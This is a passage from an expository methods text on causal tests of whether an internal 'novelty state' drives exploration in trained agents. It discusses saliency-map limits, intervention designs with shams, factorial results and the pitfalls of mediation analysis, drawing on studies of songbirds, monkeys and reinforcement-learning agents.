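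The parietal result is still debatable because Jeurissen and colleagues later saw a temporary bias when they silenced parietal cortex. Katz and colleagues had found no effect early or late, so compensation may not explain the difference between the studies.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found a similar problem with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a game screen that most affect a network's output. In the game Amidar, a player covers a board while avoiding enemies. The maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player, which might suggest that the trained agent used the score to find its way. The researchers tested this by changing only the displayed score, for example by freezing it or making it count down from 3,000. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, but the maps stayed almost the same. How much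 the maps changed was only weakly correlated with how much the reward changed, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.27.

The agent did depend on the score, but the saliency maps could not show how. Atrey and colleagues also reviewed 46 claims that other papers had based on such maps, and found that only three came with further experimental evidence. A map that highlights an unopened door would also be weak evidence that novelty attracts an agent. A better test would replace the door with one the agent has already opened, in the same position, and see whether the agent still goes there.

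### Interventions that change several states

Atrey and colleagues call an intervention "fat-hand" if it is meant to change one thing but also changes others that matter. For example, moving a game character closer to an enemy also changes which paths the character can take. The philosopher Markus Eronen argued in 2020 that most psychological interventions are like this, and that imprecise measures of mental states make it hard to know what else has changed. Asking people to recall a frightening event may make them anxious, but also more alert and more distracted. Drugs have the same weakness, which is one reason their effects on exploration conflict.

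Comparing manipulations with different side effects can help isolate the effect of an internal state. Suppose a frightening film raises both anxiety and arousal and increases exploration by 6 percentage points, while a short run raises arousal just as much without raising anxiety and increases exploration by 5 points. If the effects of anxiety and arousal add up, and the film and the run have no other relevant effects, anxiety accounts for only 1 of the 6 points. A researcher who used only the film might have attributed all 6 points to anxiety.

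### The test, step by step

Suppose a trained program explores buildings, and researchers have found a direction in its activation space along which activity is usually high in new rooms and low in familiar ones. The following test would show whether this "novelty state" causes the program to explore.

1. List the rival explanations and write down what each predicts, as in the table below.
2. Fix the measure of exploration before seeing any results. It should include choices in which the program gives up reward for information, and it should separate directed from random exploration.
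3. Remove the state by holding it at a low value in new rooms. The value should come from the program's own normal runs, and chance should decide which runs receive the intervention.
4. Add the state by holding it at a high value, also from normal runs, in familiar rooms.
5. Grade the dose by trying several values in between. If exploration changes only when the state goes beyond its normal range, the push may be working by an abnormal route.
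6. Run shams. One should overwrite the state with the value it already has, which should change nothing. Another should make an equally large change along a direction in which the activations normally vary just as much. This is stricter than the shuffled vector in the bandit study.
7. Check other abilities, such as making valid moves and reaching a known goal quickly.
8. Restore the state and see whether exploration returns to its usual level.
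9. Repeat everything in several programs trained from different random starting weights, and count each program, not each step, as one independent result.

| Explanation | State held low in new rooms | State held high in familiar rooms |
|---|---|---|
| The state drives exploration | Less exploration | More exploration |
| The state drives exploration, but a backup can replace it | Little change | More exploration |
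| New rooms raise the state and exploration separately | No change | No change |
| The program needs the state to act at all | Less exploration, more failed moves | No increase |

The second row shows why researchers need to add the state as well as remove it. Removal alone could not distinguish a state with a good backup from one that has no effect on exploration.

Restoration works best when the intervention is reversible. In *Vocal Experimentation in the Juvenile Songbird Requires a Basal Ganglia Circuit*, researchers injected drugs to temporarily silence parts of the song system in young zebra finches, which vary their songs as they learn. Because the drugs wear off, researchers can compare the same bird before, during and after silencing. If the agent is a program, they can save its complete state just before the intervention and rerun it from there. They should also check that the internal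 state has returned, because behaviour can recover without it. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* reports that songbirds regained their songs 30 to 90 days after researchers permanently muted many inhibitory neurons, although some of the birds' brain activity remained abnormal.

*How Do You Act?* (Meyes, Schneider and Meisen, 2020), an ablation study of control agents, shows why repeated training matters. Meyes and colleagues set between 5% and 90% of the units in one layer to zero, one block of neighbouring units at a time. An agent that balanced a pole on a cart could lose 120 of the 400 units in its first layer without harm. The same ablations usually hurt agents that first had to swing a pole or pendulum upright, although a few improved their scores. Damage to the second layer hurt mainly the agents that controlled a cart. Meyes and colleagues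 suggest that the first layer represents swinging up and the second controlling the cart.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the study did not train several agents on each task. Differences that seem to come from the tasks could come from chance variation between training runs, a limit that Meyes and colleagues acknowledge. The scores also fall whenever an ablation disrupts control for any reason. To repeat the study in new agents, researchers would have to find the relevant state in each agent before intervening on it, because units 100 to 119 in one agent don't correspond to units 100 to 119 in another.

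### A factorial example

One experiment can cover both the adding and removing steps by testing every combination of the two kinds of room and three settings of the state. This is called a factorial design. These invented results for the building explorer show the percentage of its steps that are exploratory.

| State | New rooms | Familiar rooms | Effect of novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to vary | 60% | 10% | 50 points |
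| Held low | 20% | 8% | 12 points |
| Held high | 62% | 45% | 17 points |

Holding the state low removes two-thirds of the exploration in new rooms, and holding it high more than quadruples exploration in familiar ones. If the sham interventions change nothing and the program can still move normally, the state is a cause of exploration. But the program still explores new rooms more than familiar ones when the state cannot change, so new rooms must also increase exploration in a way that doesn't depend on the state changing.

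The researchers can also ask how much of novelty's effect depends on the state varying. For a state held at level m,

share = 1 − (effect of novelty with the state held at m) / (effect of novelty with the state free)

The share is 76% (1 − 12/50) with the state held low and 66% (1 − 17/50) with it held high. Both figures are correct, but they measure slightly different things.

They differ because the state and the surroundings interact. Raising the state from low to high adds 42 points of exploration in new rooms but only 37 in familiar ones, and this 5-point gap is the difference between 17 and 12. If the state added the same amount in both kinds of room, novelty's remaining effect would be the same at either level of the state, and so would the share.

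The shares also depend on the scale. On the log-odds scale, which researchers often use for probabilities, they are 59% with the state held low and 73% with it held high, so their order reverses. Researchers should therefore report all six exploration rates, not just a share.

A high share can also result from damage. If holding the state low stopped the program from moving, exploration would fall to 0% in both kinds of room. Novelty would then have no effect, so the share would be 100%, even if the state had nothing specific to do with exploration.

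Such comparisons can have large sampling errors. If each held rate came from 1,000 independent steps, the 5-point difference between 12 and 17 points would have a standard error of about 2.7 points (p ≈ 0.06). Consecutive steps in one building are not independent, so the real uncertainty would be larger.

### Mediation analysis without the intervention

Researchers who cannot set a state sometimes use mediation analysis to estimate how much of an effect passes through it, as in the study of monkeys' pupils. Here, they would record the state as it varied freely, then compare new and familiar rooms on steps where the state had the same level. Suppose the state has only two levels and nothing else links it to exploration. The rates in the table then imply that it is high on about 95% of steps in new rooms and 5% in familiar ones. The analysis would therefore depend heavily on the few steps when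 the state was low in a new room or high in a familiar one.

Those exceptions may be unusual in other ways. Suppose the state has no effect on exploration, but seeing a goal both lowers the state and makes the program head straight for the goal. Exploration might then be 20% on low-state steps in new rooms, just as in the experiment. Anyone using this analysis would attribute the drop to the state, even though forcing the state low would have left exploration at 60%.

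A mediation analysis that doesn't intervene on the state relies on the assumption that researchers have accounted for every common cause of the state and exploration, and for anything that affects both the surroundings and either the state or exploration. Assigning rooms at random removes confounding of the surroundings, but not confounding between the state and exploration. The usual methods for splitting an effect into direct and indirect parts have another problem if the surroundings influence a common cause of the state and exploration. For example, new rooms might contain more visible goals, which affect both. Adjusting for goals would then remove part of novelty's effect, while ignoring them would leave the state and exploration confounded.

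The analysis also needs an accurate measure of the state. Suppose the state affects exploration as in the factorial experiment, but the researchers' probe mislabels 10% of steps at random. In new rooms, where the state is nearly always high, most steps labelled "low" would actually be high. The exploration rate on steps labelled "low" would be about 49% in new rooms and 8% in familiar ones. With the state low, novelty would appear to raise exploration by 41 points instead of 12, and the estimated share of novelty's effect that depends on the state would drop from 76% to less than 20%.
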